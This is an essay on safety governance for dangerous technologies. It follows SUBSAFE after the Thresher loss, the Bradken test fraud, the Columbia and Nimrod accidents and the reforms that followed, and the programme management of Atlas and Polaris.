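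*Thresher* began its dive at 7:47 a.m. on 10 April, in water 8,400 feet deep. An escort ship, *Skylark*, kept in touch by underwater telephone. At about 9:13 the men on *Skylark*'s bridge heard a calm voice say, "Experiencing minor difficulties. Have positive up angle. Attempting to blow." Blowing means forcing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air to make the submarine lighter. A garbled message came at 9:17. A minute later *Skylark*'s navigator heard what he took to be a ship breaking up.

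A naval court of inquiry heard 121 witnesses and reconstructed a probable sequence. A pipe joint in the engine room, possibly a brazed one, failed. Seawater sprayed onto electrical equipment and caused short circuits, which shut down the reactor. A submarine at great depth climbs mainly by driving itself upwards, so without propulsion *Thresher* depended on its ballast tanks. The crew tried to blow the water out of them, but this failed too, and the boat sank until the pressure crushed it.

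The best-supported part of this sequence concerns the ballast tanks. Robert Panoff, one of Rickover's engineers, suggested testing the system on *Tinosa*, a sister ship still at the yard. When the court did so, moisture in the fast-moving air froze on strainers inside the valves and blocked them within about 30 seconds. The valve makers had added the strainers without being asked. Nobody had required a design that would resist icing, and crews almost never blew their tanks at full pressure, so the fault had stayed hidden.

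The role of the reactor was more controversial. Rear Admiral John Maurer, who spoke for the submarine fleet's officers, told Congress that Rickover's rigid restart procedures could have kept the reactor shut down until it was too late. Rickover called it nonsense to think that a crew would follow a routine to its death. His staff reviewed the underwater sound recordings with the specialists who had analysed them, and found that the recordings could not show whether the reactor had even slowed. The court had also assembled its "most probable" case from parts of several computer runs. When Portsmouth reran the case with times from *Skylark*'s log and other corrections, the simulated submarine reached the surface. Rickover had his own reputation to protect, and he did shorten the restart time after the accident, though he said this continued earlier work.

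Duncan doubted the flooding theory for a simpler reason. The propulsion plant seems to have slowed or stopped at about 9:11, and it is hard to believe that Harvey's crew would have called a leak big enough to cause this a minor difficulty two minutes later. He thought something less serious might have gone wrong first, and that the boat could not stop sinking once the valves froze. Even so, Sullivan presented the flooding sequence to Congress in 2003 as the Navy's view of what happened, while admitting that nobody knows the exact cause.

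The case for reform didn't depend on settling this, because investigators had found substandard joints, valves that froze and a yard that had stopped looking for defects, any of which could have sunk another boat. They also found that the X-ray films of *Thresher*'s non-nuclear welds had disappeared, so nobody could check the welds.

### What SUBSAFE covers

The Bureau of Ships set up SUBSAFE in June 1963 and issued its certification rules that December. The programme aims to keep the hull watertight and to ensure that the crew can control a flood and bring the boat back to the surface. It does not cover fire, weapons or the reactor, which have their own safety programmes. Engineers use diagrams to mark the structures, systems and components that matter for these aims, and everything marked lies inside the "certification boundary".

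The design requirements came largely from what investigators had learned about *Thresher*. New submarines were to have fewer openings in the hull and fewer joints in their seawater pipes. Critical joints had to be either X-rayed welds or brazed joints that had passed an ultrasonic test. Designers added valves the crew could close remotely and a simpler emergency system for blowing the tanks. The Navy limited how deep each submarine already in service could dive until it had been modified.

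Inside the boundary, every claim that a part is sound needs objective quality evidence. *Engineering a Safer World*, by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, explains that the programme does not use probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how likely a failure is, because the evidence must be verifiable. An inspector can measure how much of a joint has bonded but cannot inspect an estimate that the joint has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. However, this evidence alone does not let the Navy compare a slightly weak joint with a slightly slow valve and decide which to fix first.

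### One valve, from the foundry to the sea

Suppose a foundry casts the body of a valve that will shut off a seawater pipe near the hull. If the valve fails at depth, the sea can get in, so the valve falls within the SUBSAFE boundary and the purchase order includes SUBSAFE's requirements. The foundry tests samples of the metal for strength and toughness and sends the results with the casting.

At the shipyard, an inspector checks that the valve is the one the yard ordered. Staff then track it in storage so that the right valve reaches the right pipe. A certificate alone is weak protection against a mix-up. In a 1962 speech, Rickover described a submarine fitting that had complete paperwork and "nickel-copper" etched into the metal but was made of stainless steel, which seawater could have corroded.

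A welder then joins the valve to the pipe. He must have passed a formal test in the specific welding procedure he is using, and the instruments used on the job must be calibrated. Inspectors examine the weld, often with X-rays. Workers fill the pipe with water under pressure to check for leaks, and later open and close the valve as part of the whole system. At each step, the people responsible sign a record of what they did and found, and the Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine.

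When the submarine is nearly finished, typically after about five years of building, the shipyard and the Navy office that supervises it formally state that the work complies. A team from headquarters audits a sample of the records and installed equipment, which may or may not include this valve. The programme manager then takes the complete file to the certifying official, who can approve sea trials. Another review follows the trials before the submarine may operate without restrictions.

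Several years later, a mechanic has to open the valve to replace a worn seal. The earlier records no longer prove that it is sound, because he has disturbed it. He therefore works under "re-entry control", in which a document sets out the job and the standards it must meet, and the people who authorise, perform and check the work all sign it. They test the valve again and add the results to the file. Even if nobody opens it, a valve like this may need periodic inspection for wear and corrosion. The Navy first developed the programme for these inspections in 1969 so that the submarine *Queenfish* could operate for an extra year.

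This is a lot of paperwork for one valve, but it would have made Portsmouth's decision in December 1962 much harder to hide. The certifying official would have expected a test result for each critical brazed joint, and the missing ones would have been obvious.

### Three offices, and the audits that check them

People in the programme call its division of responsibility a "three-legged stool". The technical authority approves a range of acceptable designs, and the programme manager has to choose from them. A manager who is short of money can pick the cheapest approved valve but can't approve a cheaper one. The third leg, a safety and quality assurance office, checks that both follow the rules.

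The safety office became independent only in September 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began. The Navy had ordered a review of the whole programme in 1984, and Sullivan told Congress that the Navy made the office independent to strengthen compliance with the rules. The office's audits then found discrepancies, and there were a number of incidents and breakdowns in SUBSAFE components. The Navy's chief engineer responded by appointing a senior review group, which found that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to treat standards as goals. Rickover had complained about the same attitude among manufacturers before *Thresher* sank.

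Until 1986, auditors examined only individual ships. Leveson explains that the Navy then also began auditing organisations every two years, including shipyards, contractors and its own headquarters. If a ship audit finds a bad weld, an audit of the yard can find the poor training or supervision that keeps producing such welds. A typical team has 20 to 30 people, about four-fifths of them from other SUBSAFE facilities, who can take what they learn back to their own workplaces.

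These audits are meant to be friendly. The auditors begin by assuming that the facility is following the rules and look for evidence to confirm it. They avoid blaming individuals, and the facility helps to make their report accurate. This approach gives honest people good reason to admit mistakes, but it works much less well against somebody who is deliberately hiding them.

The Navy also uses annual training to remind staff of the loss of *Thresher*. Everyone from apprentices to admirals watches a video about it, and Sullivan said they also listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Remembering the loss can make people careful, but the memory is much easier to maintain in a service that builds and runs one kind of vessel than in an organisation with many unrelated products.

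### The record since 1963

According to Sullivan, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years on average. After SUBSAFE began, it lost one, *Scorpion*, which was not SUBSAFE-certified and sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. When Sullivan testified in 2003, the Navy had never lost a certified submarine, and Leveson reported the same several years later.

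This is an impressive record, but the average makes the improvement look sharper than it was. Leveson lists only three losses between the end of the Second World War and 1963, including *Thresher*, or roughly one every six years. Submarines had therefore already become safer before SUBSAFE, probably because newer boats were better. SUBSAFE's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of later designs and of the nuclear training that crews received at the same time.

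The Navy can fairly leave *Scorpion* out of the record of certified boats. But Sullivan also said that, judging by the evidence, SUBSAFE would not have prevented its loss. If he was right, a certified submarine could have sunk in the same way.

The best test of a certified hull came in January 2005, when USS *San Francisco* ran head-on into an underwater mountain. One sailor died and others were injured. The bow was badly damaged, but the pressure hull held, the reactor kept running and the emergency blow system worked. The submarine surfaced and returned to port under its own power. SUBSAFE had served its purpose, and the accident provided better evidence of this than a year without accidents would have, because it tested several of the things the programme certifies.

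### False steel tests at Bradken

SUBSAFE's records help only if the people who write them are honest. Elaine Thomas, the director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. Fox News reported, from her plea agreement, that she did so from 1985 to 2017. The foundry, which Bradken bought in 2008, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-yield steel castings. *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing*, a 2022 Department of Justice release, says she falsified results for over 240 productions of steel, about half the castings the foundry made for the Navy. The affected parts went into 30 submarines.

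The false results began in the same year that the Navy made its safety office independent, and they continued through three decades of the new audits. They came to light after a laboratory employee noticed in May 2017 that someone had altered test cards. The Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020) reports that Bradken told the Navy about the findings but then made misleading statements suggesting that the discrepancies were not fraud, which delayed efforts to deal with the risk. Prosecutors found no evidence that managers had known about the falsified tests before May 2017.

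The false figures looked like objective quality evidence because they were recorded as measurements of strength and toughness, which another person could in principle have checked. But an auditor who compares a test card with the specification will pass a false number as readily as a true one, so somebody had to test the metal again. Thomas had falsified the results for about half the castings. If a laboratory had retested ten castings chosen at random from the whole period, there would have been about a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one had a falsified result. A retest might still have missed a result that was only slightly wrong, but the Navy would have had many chances to catch one in 32 years.

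At Thomas's sentencing, the judge called her offence "a crime of pride and ego" and said Thomas had thought she knew better than the people who set the standards. Thomas received 30 months in prison and a $50,000 fine. If the judge was right about her motive, she resembled the managers at Portsmouth, who were so confident in their brazed joints that they stopped testing them. In both cases, people close to the work decided privately that a requirement was stricter than necessary.

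Shipyard work has the same weakness. In 2024 Newport News Shipbuilding, which builds submarines and aircraft carriers, disclosed that some of its welders had not followed required procedures. A welder's signature is supposed to certify that the work met the requirements. An X-ray can reveal a crack or a gap, but it may not show that the welder used the wrong technique, so for some requirements the signature is the main evidence.

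The Navy didn't lose a submarine because of the Bradken steel. It spent nearly $14 million and 50,000 hours of engineering work assessing the parts, and it now monitors some of them. Its records probably made the assessment possible, because engineers need to know which boat contains each casting before they can assess the risk. The hulls may also have enough margin to tolerate weaker steel. *San Francisco*'s survival is poor evidence of this, because the submarine was 26 years old when it hit the mountain and its original hull predated the false tests.

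### What the narrow scope leaves out

Leveson thinks that SUBSAFE's narrow scope makes its strictness practical. The Navy can insist on signatures, retesting and lifelong records for a seawater valve because it doesn't demand them for bunks and coffee machines. A clear boundary also makes arguments shorter, because an engineer can check a diagram to see whether a pipe needs a SUBSAFE record. If the programme promised to make submarines "safe", engineers would have to argue about every part.

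Other people are responsible for preventing the many kinds of submarine loss that fall outside SUBSAFE's boundary. SUBSAFE helped *San Francisco* survive a collision with an underwater mountain, but it did nothing to prevent the collision. In 1973 Rickover discovered that a faulty gauge had let the submarine *Greenling* operate far deeper than its crew thought. Perfect pipe joints would have offered little protection if the boat had gone deep enough to crush its hull. Fires and weapons accidents can also kill a crew, and the programmes meant to prevent them do not have SUBSAFE's extra requirements.

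SUBSAFE also doesn't cover the decision to build a particular submarine. A certification programme can establish that a boat meets the requirements for its test depth, but somebody else has to decide whether diving that deep is worth the danger. Before *Thresher* was built, officers argued about whether to build more of an older design while they learned from a single new boat. The Navy instead committed to a whole class before the first one had been to sea. After the accident, Rickover still thought that the service had not weighed the tactical benefits of deeper, faster submarines against the risks.

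## Independence from the programme: Columbia, Nimrod and the reforms that followed

SUBSAFE works partly because the engineers who own its requirements do not answer to the people trying to finish the submarine. NASA and the UK Ministry of Defence also had safety staff, safety reviews and outside advisers when each suffered a fatal accident. The space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. An RAF Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing 14. Investigators of both accidents found that the checks on each programme had weakened years earlier.

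### Four conditions for independence

An engineer is independent of a programme if she meets four conditions. Her salary and the cost of her analysis come from a budget that the programme manager does not control. Someone outside the programme appraises her work and decides her promotion. The programme cannot depart from a technical requirement unless she, or someone above her in the same reporting chain, grants a waiver. She has enough knowledge, data and staff of her own to tell when the programme's engineers are wrong. The first two conditions protect her from pressure, the third lets her block a departure rather than only complain about it, and the fourth lets her recognise what is wrong.

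An adviser has less power than an independent technical authority. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which could study NASA's plans and warn about them but could not stop a launch. Auditors usually arrive after somebody has made the weld or signed the waiver, so an audit helps later decisions more than the one it examines. Naval Reactors is not an independent technical authority either, because its director is also the programme manager.

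### How NASA got used to foam

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the loss of the shuttle to this strike, which made a hole in the heat-resistant front edge of the wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere at the end of its 16-day mission, hot air entered through the hole and melted the aluminium structure inside.

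Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see the damage as a maintenance problem to fix between flights. Two missions before Columbia's last, foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the booster rockets. At the review before the next launch, managers repeated earlier assessments of foam loss and approved the flight without finding out why the foam had come off. That shuttle returned safely, and nobody raised the strike at the review for Columbia. While Columbia was in orbit, the chair of the mission management team looked up the argument for approving the earlier launch and called it "lousy" in an email. Each safe landing had made the foam seem less dangerous, although it showed only that foam had not yet hit a weak spot hard enough to destroy a shuttle.

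Engineers saw the strike on the launch video. A Debris Assessment Team asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but Shuttle managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the managers had decided that the strike was a maintenance matter long before any analysis began. The engineers therefore had to prove that the wing was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. The Board thought that an organisation that runs dangerous machines should instead demand proof that they are safe.

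Without pictures, the team relied on Crater, a computer model for estimating damage from small debris. The piece of foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater could reliably model. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and the Houston engineers were doing it for the first time without guidance from their experienced colleagues. The shuttle programme had predicted in October 2002 that the move would increase risk. The team's findings took 40 minutes to present to one group of officials, but only three minutes were spent on them when they reached the mission management team. Pictures might not have saved the crew. Managers were convinced, without having studied the question, that nothing could be done about a damaged wing.

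The Board also blamed schedule pressure, including pressure to launch Node 2, a part of the International Space Station. It thought the importance of the schedule, combined with shrinking resources, had gradually led managers and engineers to miss warnings. Such a gradual influence is harder to show than a refused request, but it fits the way foam loss passed one review after another.

### Safety staff who worked for the programme

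NASA officials told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the safety staff at the meetings about Columbia were largely silent. Shuttle managers "bought" safety work from offices at NASA's centres, so those offices depended on funding from the programme they were checking. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, which required him to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

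After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a safety office independent of its programmes, with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up an office at headquarters but left the centres' safety staff dependent on programme funding. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA still had not changed it when Columbia was lost.

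The programme also controlled waivers of its own technical requirements. NASA listed 4,222 shuttle hazards that could each destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three-quarters. A waiver could be reasonable, because some parts could not be redesigned or replaced. But more than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years, so the programme had little idea whether the original reasons for them still held.

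### The Board's remedy and NASA's response

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force. It noted that SUBSAFE granted few waivers and was relatively immune to budget pressure. It recommended that NASA create an independent technical engineering authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Board member Stephen Turcotte gave the reason in a remark reported by the journalist Graham Warwick: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would set technical standards, have sole power to waive them, verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and decide what counted as an anomaly. The last power might have mattered most in the case of the foam, because managers had stopped treating foam strikes as anomalies.

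Naval Reactors was an awkward model for this separation. SpaceNews reported that Admiral Bowman, then its director, told Congress he was also its chief safety officer and heard about every safety issue as it happened, with no layers of management to filter it. Some of what the Board admired at Naval Reactors also had little to do with independence. Its leaders asked for minority opinions, and since 1996 the office had taught more than 5,000 people in its programme about the Challenger accident. NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

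In its follow-up, *Organizational Structure*, NASA conceded that its safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence. SpaceNews reported that in 2004 NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, chose Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, to help set up the new technical authority. Cantrell had briefed the Board on SUBSAFE, and NASA adopted the Navy's practice of giving warrants to individual engineers. In its implementation plan that year, NASA also described a new Engineering and Safety Center, which would do its own tests and analysis to supply some of the knowledge the safety staff had lacked.

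The warrant holders were soon assessing the risks of the next shuttle flight. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) describes private complaints about how long this was taking while Discovery moved to its launch pad. Wayne Hale, who by then chaired the mission management team, praised the "serious independent engineering evaluation". Hale had good reason to praise it in public, so the private complaints are probably better evidence that the engineers were doing more than signing forms.

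Seven members of the outside group that assessed NASA's recovery were more critical. They warned in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) that judging each recommendation separately could give a misleading impression of accomplishment. One of the seven was William Wegner, who had been Rickover's deputy at Naval Reactors.

NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* later described a less absolute form of independence. Only named individuals hold technical authority. They must be able to trace it back to the administrator, and their funding does not come from the programme. If a holder and a programme official disagree, the dispute moves up the technical and programme chains one level at a time until somebody resolves it, and the administrator can make the final decision. Programme officials can therefore still prevail in a dispute about safety, but they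 have to persuade increasingly senior people who have also heard the other side.

### The Nimrod safety case

Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, led the inquiry into the loss of Nimrod XV230. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributed the loss to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

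A good safety case should have found this danger. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, and the ministry's own Nimrod team had written one, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, in a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for one part of the work at more than £3 million, and explains that a suitable assessment would have identified the risks from later modifications, including the air-to-air refuelling equipment. But people treated the safety case as paperwork, partly because the aircraft had been successful for so long. The independent adviser did not prevent these failures, and the false sense of security that resulted made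 the safety case worse than having no document at all.

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing these documents with short "risk cases". According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, one of his principles was that they should be home-grown. The people who write a safety case learn the most from it, so if a contractor writes it, the ministry may learn little about its own aircraft.

He also looked beyond the Nimrod team. In *The Nimrod Review* he described a "tsunami" of cuts and reorganisation that followed a 1998 defence review and shifted attention from airworthiness towards business and financial targets. The British Armed Forces Federation's summary, *Nimrod Review*, adds that he found the ministry undervalued its engineers and had diluted their skills.

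*Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a self-published website, disputes this account of the cuts and puts the worst damage earlier. It claims that the direct airworthiness budget was cut by 28 per cent three times in a row from 1991, which would have left it at about 37 per cent of its original size. These figures are unverified. If they are right, Haddon-Cave blamed some of the wrong people, but his wider point that cuts had weakened the system is stronger.

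### The Military Aviation Authority and duty holders

The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations. In April 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), which writes the safety rules for all British military aviation, checks whether people follow them and can enforce them. Like the civil regulator, the MAA is independent of the people who design, maintain and fly the aircraft.

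Duty holders, not the MAA, decide whether the risk of a particular flight is worth taking. They are named commanders with personal legal responsibility for the risk to life from the flying they oversee. According to FlightGlobal's *UK Military Aviation Authority boss outlines safety*, the chain of responsibility starts with the heads of the three services, who are the senior duty holders. Below them are operating duty holders, such as the commander of an RAF group, and then delivery duty holders, such as the commander of an air station.

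The operating duty holder owns the safety case for each type of aircraft under his command. He must personally issue a safety statement declaring that the risks to life are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that reducing them further would take disproportionate effort. The aircraft cannot fly if he withdraws the statement or never issues one (Atherton, 2014). A draft Military Aviation Authority rule also requires duty holders to appoint a chief air engineer, among others, to support them.

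A duty holder is not independent in the Columbia Board's sense, because he is also responsible for getting missions flown. The idea is that a commander will take more care over a risk if he has to accept it in his own name. Britain therefore put an independent organisation in charge of the rules but left risk acceptance with commanders. *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (Toy, 2014) noted that the government also rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal that the MAA should control "release to service", the formal permission for a type of aircraft to enter military use.

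Outside auditors judged the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) fit for purpose in 2014. The MAA External Audit Panel (2017) was also positive overall. Its nine members spent a week interviewing MAA staff, commanders and companies, and found that the people the MAA regulates thought the duty holder system added real value. Military speakers told the MAA much the same at a conference marking ten years since the Nimrod Review. This is good evidence that people in military aviation value the system, but much weaker evidence that it has prevented accidents. Showing that would require comparing accident rates before and after 2010.

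The 2017 panel also found problems. Some people worried that commanders and contractors were relying on the MAA as a "goalkeeper" to catch whatever they missed, and others were confused about whether it was there to police them or help them. The MAA received about 13,000 safety reports a year and lacked the staff time to find all the patterns in them. Its staff knew about safety concerns with two aircraft, the Sentry and the Tutor, but the database meant to give an overview showed no problems with either. Military staff stayed for only 15 months to two years, and the panel thought the MAA had too few of the right people. The panel also recommended more emphasis on safe outcomes and less on serving the process, which was close to what Haddon-Cave had said about the Nimrod safety case.

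### How the US Navy's technical warrants work

The US Navy gives technical authority to individual engineers, not to a regulator. The Secretary of the Navy makes the commander of NAVSEA responsible for it, and the commander delegates it to the chief engineer. Deputy warranting officers, who report to the chief engineer, grant warrants to engineers below them. Under NAVSEA's manual for the offices that supervise shipbuilders, each office's head of engineering receives such a warrant. Other warrant holders cover the design of a ship, how its combat systems fit together, or a technical field that many programmes share. Naval Reactors keeps its own authority over nuclear propulsion.

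A warrant includes duties as well as powers. Burchett's *Technical Warrant Holder* lists seven duties, including setting technical standards, keeping up expertise in the field and making unbiased decisions. Within her field, a holder can reject work that does not meet a requirement, refuse a waiver or attach conditions to one, but she cannot cancel a ship or decide how much the Navy spends on it.

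A programme manager who thinks a warrant holder was unreasonable to refuse a waiver can bring her new evidence or change his plan to meet the requirement. If they still disagree, the technical question goes up the chain that granted her warrant, as far as NAVSEA's commander if necessary. The manager can argue his case at each level, and his superiors can support him, but he cannot grant himself the waiver.

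The two chains are not completely separate, because NAVSEA makes the engineer in charge of a ship's design accountable to both the technical chain and the programme. This engineer therefore faces a conflict that other warrant holders avoid. The arrangement makes some sense, since design involves constant trade-offs and an engineer who ignored cost would design a ship the Navy couldn't afford. But it means that the Navy relies more on the engineer's integrity and on the other warrant holders than on the independence of the post.

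### The argument for independence

The case for giving independent engineers control over requirements and waivers rests on five claims:

1. Rewards for meeting cost and schedule distort a programme manager's judgement of technical risk.
2. He usually does not notice the distortion, so appointing honest managers does not remove it.
3. Engineers who depend on him for money or promotion tend to give way to his judgement.
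4. Engineers who do not depend on him, and who know enough, will catch serious mistakes that he would miss.
5. Catching those mistakes is worth the delay and expense.

The shuttle programme supports the claims about managers quite well. Its managers had persuaded themselves that foam was harmless, and they do not seem to have thought they were risking seven lives. The V-22 programme manager, who cut tests to meet a funding deadline, is another example.

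The Columbia accident only partly fits the argument about dependent engineers. The safety staff said little, as that argument would lead us to expect. But the members of the Debris Assessment Team, who also worked within the shuttle programme, saw the possible danger and asked for pictures. They lacked the power to get them, which suggests that control over decisions can matter more than an unbiased point of view.

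The evidence that independent engineers will catch serious mistakes is weaker than it seems. The Columbia Board noted that 2.9 per cent of launches failed when the Aerospace Corporation checked the rockets for the Air Force, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial launches. But the two groups may have used different rockets and had different budgets, so the checking may explain only part of the gap. Naval Reactors has an excellent safety record with a director who both runs the programme and holds technical authority over it, so independence can't be the only way to run a dangerous technology well. However, its directors are unusually well protected, with eight-year terms and legal backing. Shuttle managers had no such protection from schedule pressure, so NASA had more need of someone independent who could say no.

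Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much harm an accident would do and what the machine is for. If NASA postponed a shuttle flight, it would lose money and be embarrassed. An air force that grounds its patrol aircraft during a war may lose troops who were counting on them. This is a good reason to let a commander accept a known risk, as duty holders do, but it doesn't justify hiding the risk from him.

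### Objections to independence

Critics can argue that engineers outside the programme hear about problems late and know less about the design than the people they have to overrule. The Columbia Board described this happening to the shuttle's safety staff, who often faced people with more information and better analysis. Defenders of independence can reply that engineers with a separate budget and boss can still work alongside the programme, as the Navy's waterfront chief engineers do with shipbuilders every day. But people who work together also become friends, and the Board worried that quality inspectors inside the shuttle's processing division would become too familiar with the work they were checking. The defenders' reply is also weaker for a new technology, because everyone who understands it may work for the programme.

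Another objection is that people who can veto work but aren't responsible for delivering it will cause delays. A warrant holder who refuses a waiver doesn't have to explain to a fleet commander why his submarine is late. The Navy's rule that engineers must offer workable options reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The same is true of escalation, which means that an engineer who refuses everything will soon have to defend herself to the chief engineer. The complaints before Discovery's flight suggest that independent checking takes time, although they can't show whether NASA spent too much time on it.

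The most serious objection is that formal independence fails when an organisation has cut its expertise. NASA's shuttle budget and workforce fell by 40 per cent in the 1990s, according to Warwick. From 1996 NASA also transferred much of its responsibility for shuttle safety to a contractor, and it cut mandatory inspections by more than half. Even with a separate budget and full control over waivers in 2002, the remaining safety staff would have struggled to challenge a bad analysis of foam.

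Defenders can answer that this is why knowledge belongs in the definition of independence. The Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so it could check a rocket without trusting the people who built it. But staff and laboratories are expensive. The Columbia Board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the new authority, which would protect the authority's budget from the shuttle programme but not from headquarters. The cuts that Haddon-Cave described came from above and affected the whole ministry, so an engineer's independence from her programme manager would not protect her budget from them.

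## Programme management: one leader, wide powers and a deadline

Independent engineers guard against a programme manager who rushes, but in 1954 the US Air Force was worried about delay. It wanted an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a hydrogen bomb to the Soviet Union, before Soviet missiles could destroy American bombers on the ground. So many officials had a right to review the project that the missile might have arrived too late. The Air Force therefore gave many of their powers to one general.

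Concentrated programme authority gives one leader control of the requirements, money, contracts and testing for a single system. An engineer with technical authority can reject a valve, but she can't hire a second supplier or start building a base before the tests are finished. A leader with concentrated programme authority can do both, and can also accept a shorter range or a cruder part for now. Rickover's joint appointment gave him technical authority as well, but most programme leaders have to get it from somebody else.

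### Schriever and the Gillette Procedures

Clare (2026), in *Delegate to Innovate*, describes how Bernard Schriever, then an Air Force colonel, went to Princeton on his own initiative in May 1953 to ask the mathematician John von Neumann whether an ICBM was feasible. Von Neumann said yes, and later chaired a committee that called for a crash programme to field one by 1960. In May 1954 Trevor Gardner, the Air Force's civilian head of research, offered Schriever the job of building the missile, Atlas. Schriever accepted on condition that he could run it "without any interference from those nit-picking sons of bitches in the Pentagon".

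Schriever set up his office, the Western Development Division, near Los Angeles, close to the aircraft companies and far from Washington. Schriever (1957), in *The USAF Ballistic Missile Program*, called the work the largest military development programme the country had undertaken in peacetime. But freeing the programme from excessive review took another 18 months. In 1955 Hyde Gillette, an Air Force budget official, led a committee that included Schriever to simplify approvals. The Secretary of Defense approved its plan, known as the Gillette Procedures, that November. Neufeld (1990), in the Air Force's official history, reports that the plan cut the number of reviewing authorities from 42 to ten.

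Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964) explains how the programme saved time. One committee under the Secretary of Defense replaced separate clearances by five assistant secretaries and the Budget Bureau, and another under the Secretary of the Air Force did the same at the level below. Schriever's office put its plans, budget and reports into a single yearly document, which each committee could approve in one step. A contracting office beside his could issue letter contracts of any size, which let a company start work before the two sides had agreed the final terms. Construction had been especially slow because securing the money for a new base normally took at least 18 months. The committee put each year's building work into the same document.

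General Thomas Power, Schriever's direct superior, complained that the Air Force was holding him responsible for something he could not control. His complaint was fair, and it shows a drawback of the arrangement. Power still had to answer for Atlas, but he had lost the means to spot problems early and act on them.

Concentrated authority let Schriever decide quickly how to spend his budget, but not how large it would be, because the remaining reviewers could still refuse him money. In September 1956, despite orders to save, he asked for an increased budget of $1.672 billion for the next fiscal year, and the Air Force committee sent the plan back. According to Neufeld, Schriever returned in November with a figure about 20 per cent lower, having dropped 40 Atlas missiles and reduced tests of the nose cone for a second missile, Titan. The budget recovered only after the Soviet Union launched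 Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957.

### Building the parts, the bases and a backup

Schriever saved more time by having teams develop the engines, guidance, warhead, launch sites and crew training at the same time instead of one after another, a method that became known as concurrency. Its weakness is that a problem discovered late in one part can force engineers to redo finished work on others. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, if a fuel pump vibrated more than its specification allowed, engineers might have to redesign the engine, the missile's structure and even the warhead.

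Somebody therefore had to understand how all the parts affected one another. The Air Force normally left this job to a single main contractor, but Schriever gave it to a separate company, Ramo-Wooldridge. Its engineers wrote the specifications and settled conflicts between the companies building the missile. Those companies resented taking direction from a firm that might later compete with them, although its contract barred it from making ICBM parts without special permission. The dispute led the Air Force to set up the non-profit Aerospace Corporation in 1960. The Columbia Board later admired the corporation's checks on Air Force rockets.

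Ramo-Wooldridge had much of what a technical authority needs. Its engineers knew the missile in depth and had no manufacturing interest to protect. They worked for Schriever, though, so they were independent of the builders but not of the programme.

Schriever also paid for backups. Atlas had such thin metal walls that it needed internal pressure to keep its shape, and some engineers doubted that it would survive launch. In 1955 the Air Force hired another company to build Titan, a two-stage missile with a different airframe. Critics thought this wasteful. Gardner replied that parallel development insured against failure and that competition would save time. Like Schriever, Rickover risked large sums of money to reduce the risk of delay. He developed both water-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors. When he needed zirconium to encase reactor fuel, he had industry learn to produce it in bulk instead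 of making just enough for the first reactors (Clare, *Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power*, 2026).

### Polaris and Aegis

The Navy's Polaris programme, which put ballistic missiles in submarines, was just as fast. Rear Admiral William Raborn took charge of a new Special Projects Office in late 1955, and the first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960. Raborn met the deadline partly by accepting a first missile with a range of 1,200 nautical miles, although the Navy had wanted 1,500.

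Polaris became famous for a planning method called PERT, short for Program Evaluation and Review Technique. Planners drew a network of all the tasks and marked which had to finish before others could start. For each task they collected optimistic, likely and pessimistic estimates of the time needed. They added the optimistic and pessimistic estimates to four times the likely one, then divided the total by six. A task that would probably take six weeks, but might take four or 20, went into the plan as eight. The longest chain of dependent tasks gave the expected finishing date, and managers could see which delays would push that date back. Air & Space Forces Magazine (1964) claimed that PERT could predict critical problems long before they occurred.

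The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky reached a very different view in his 1972 history, *The Polaris System Development*. He found that many of the programme's engineers and contractors distrusted PERT and made little use of it in the early years. Its great value was political, because officials who might have interfered saw the computers and coloured charts, concluded that Raborn's office was exceptionally well run, and left it alone.

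Sapolsky's finding suggests that an organisation that copies Polaris by adopting PERT may get the charts without the skilled people and political support that made the programme work. The charts would have protected a badly run office just as well, because the officials they impressed were not checking the engineering.

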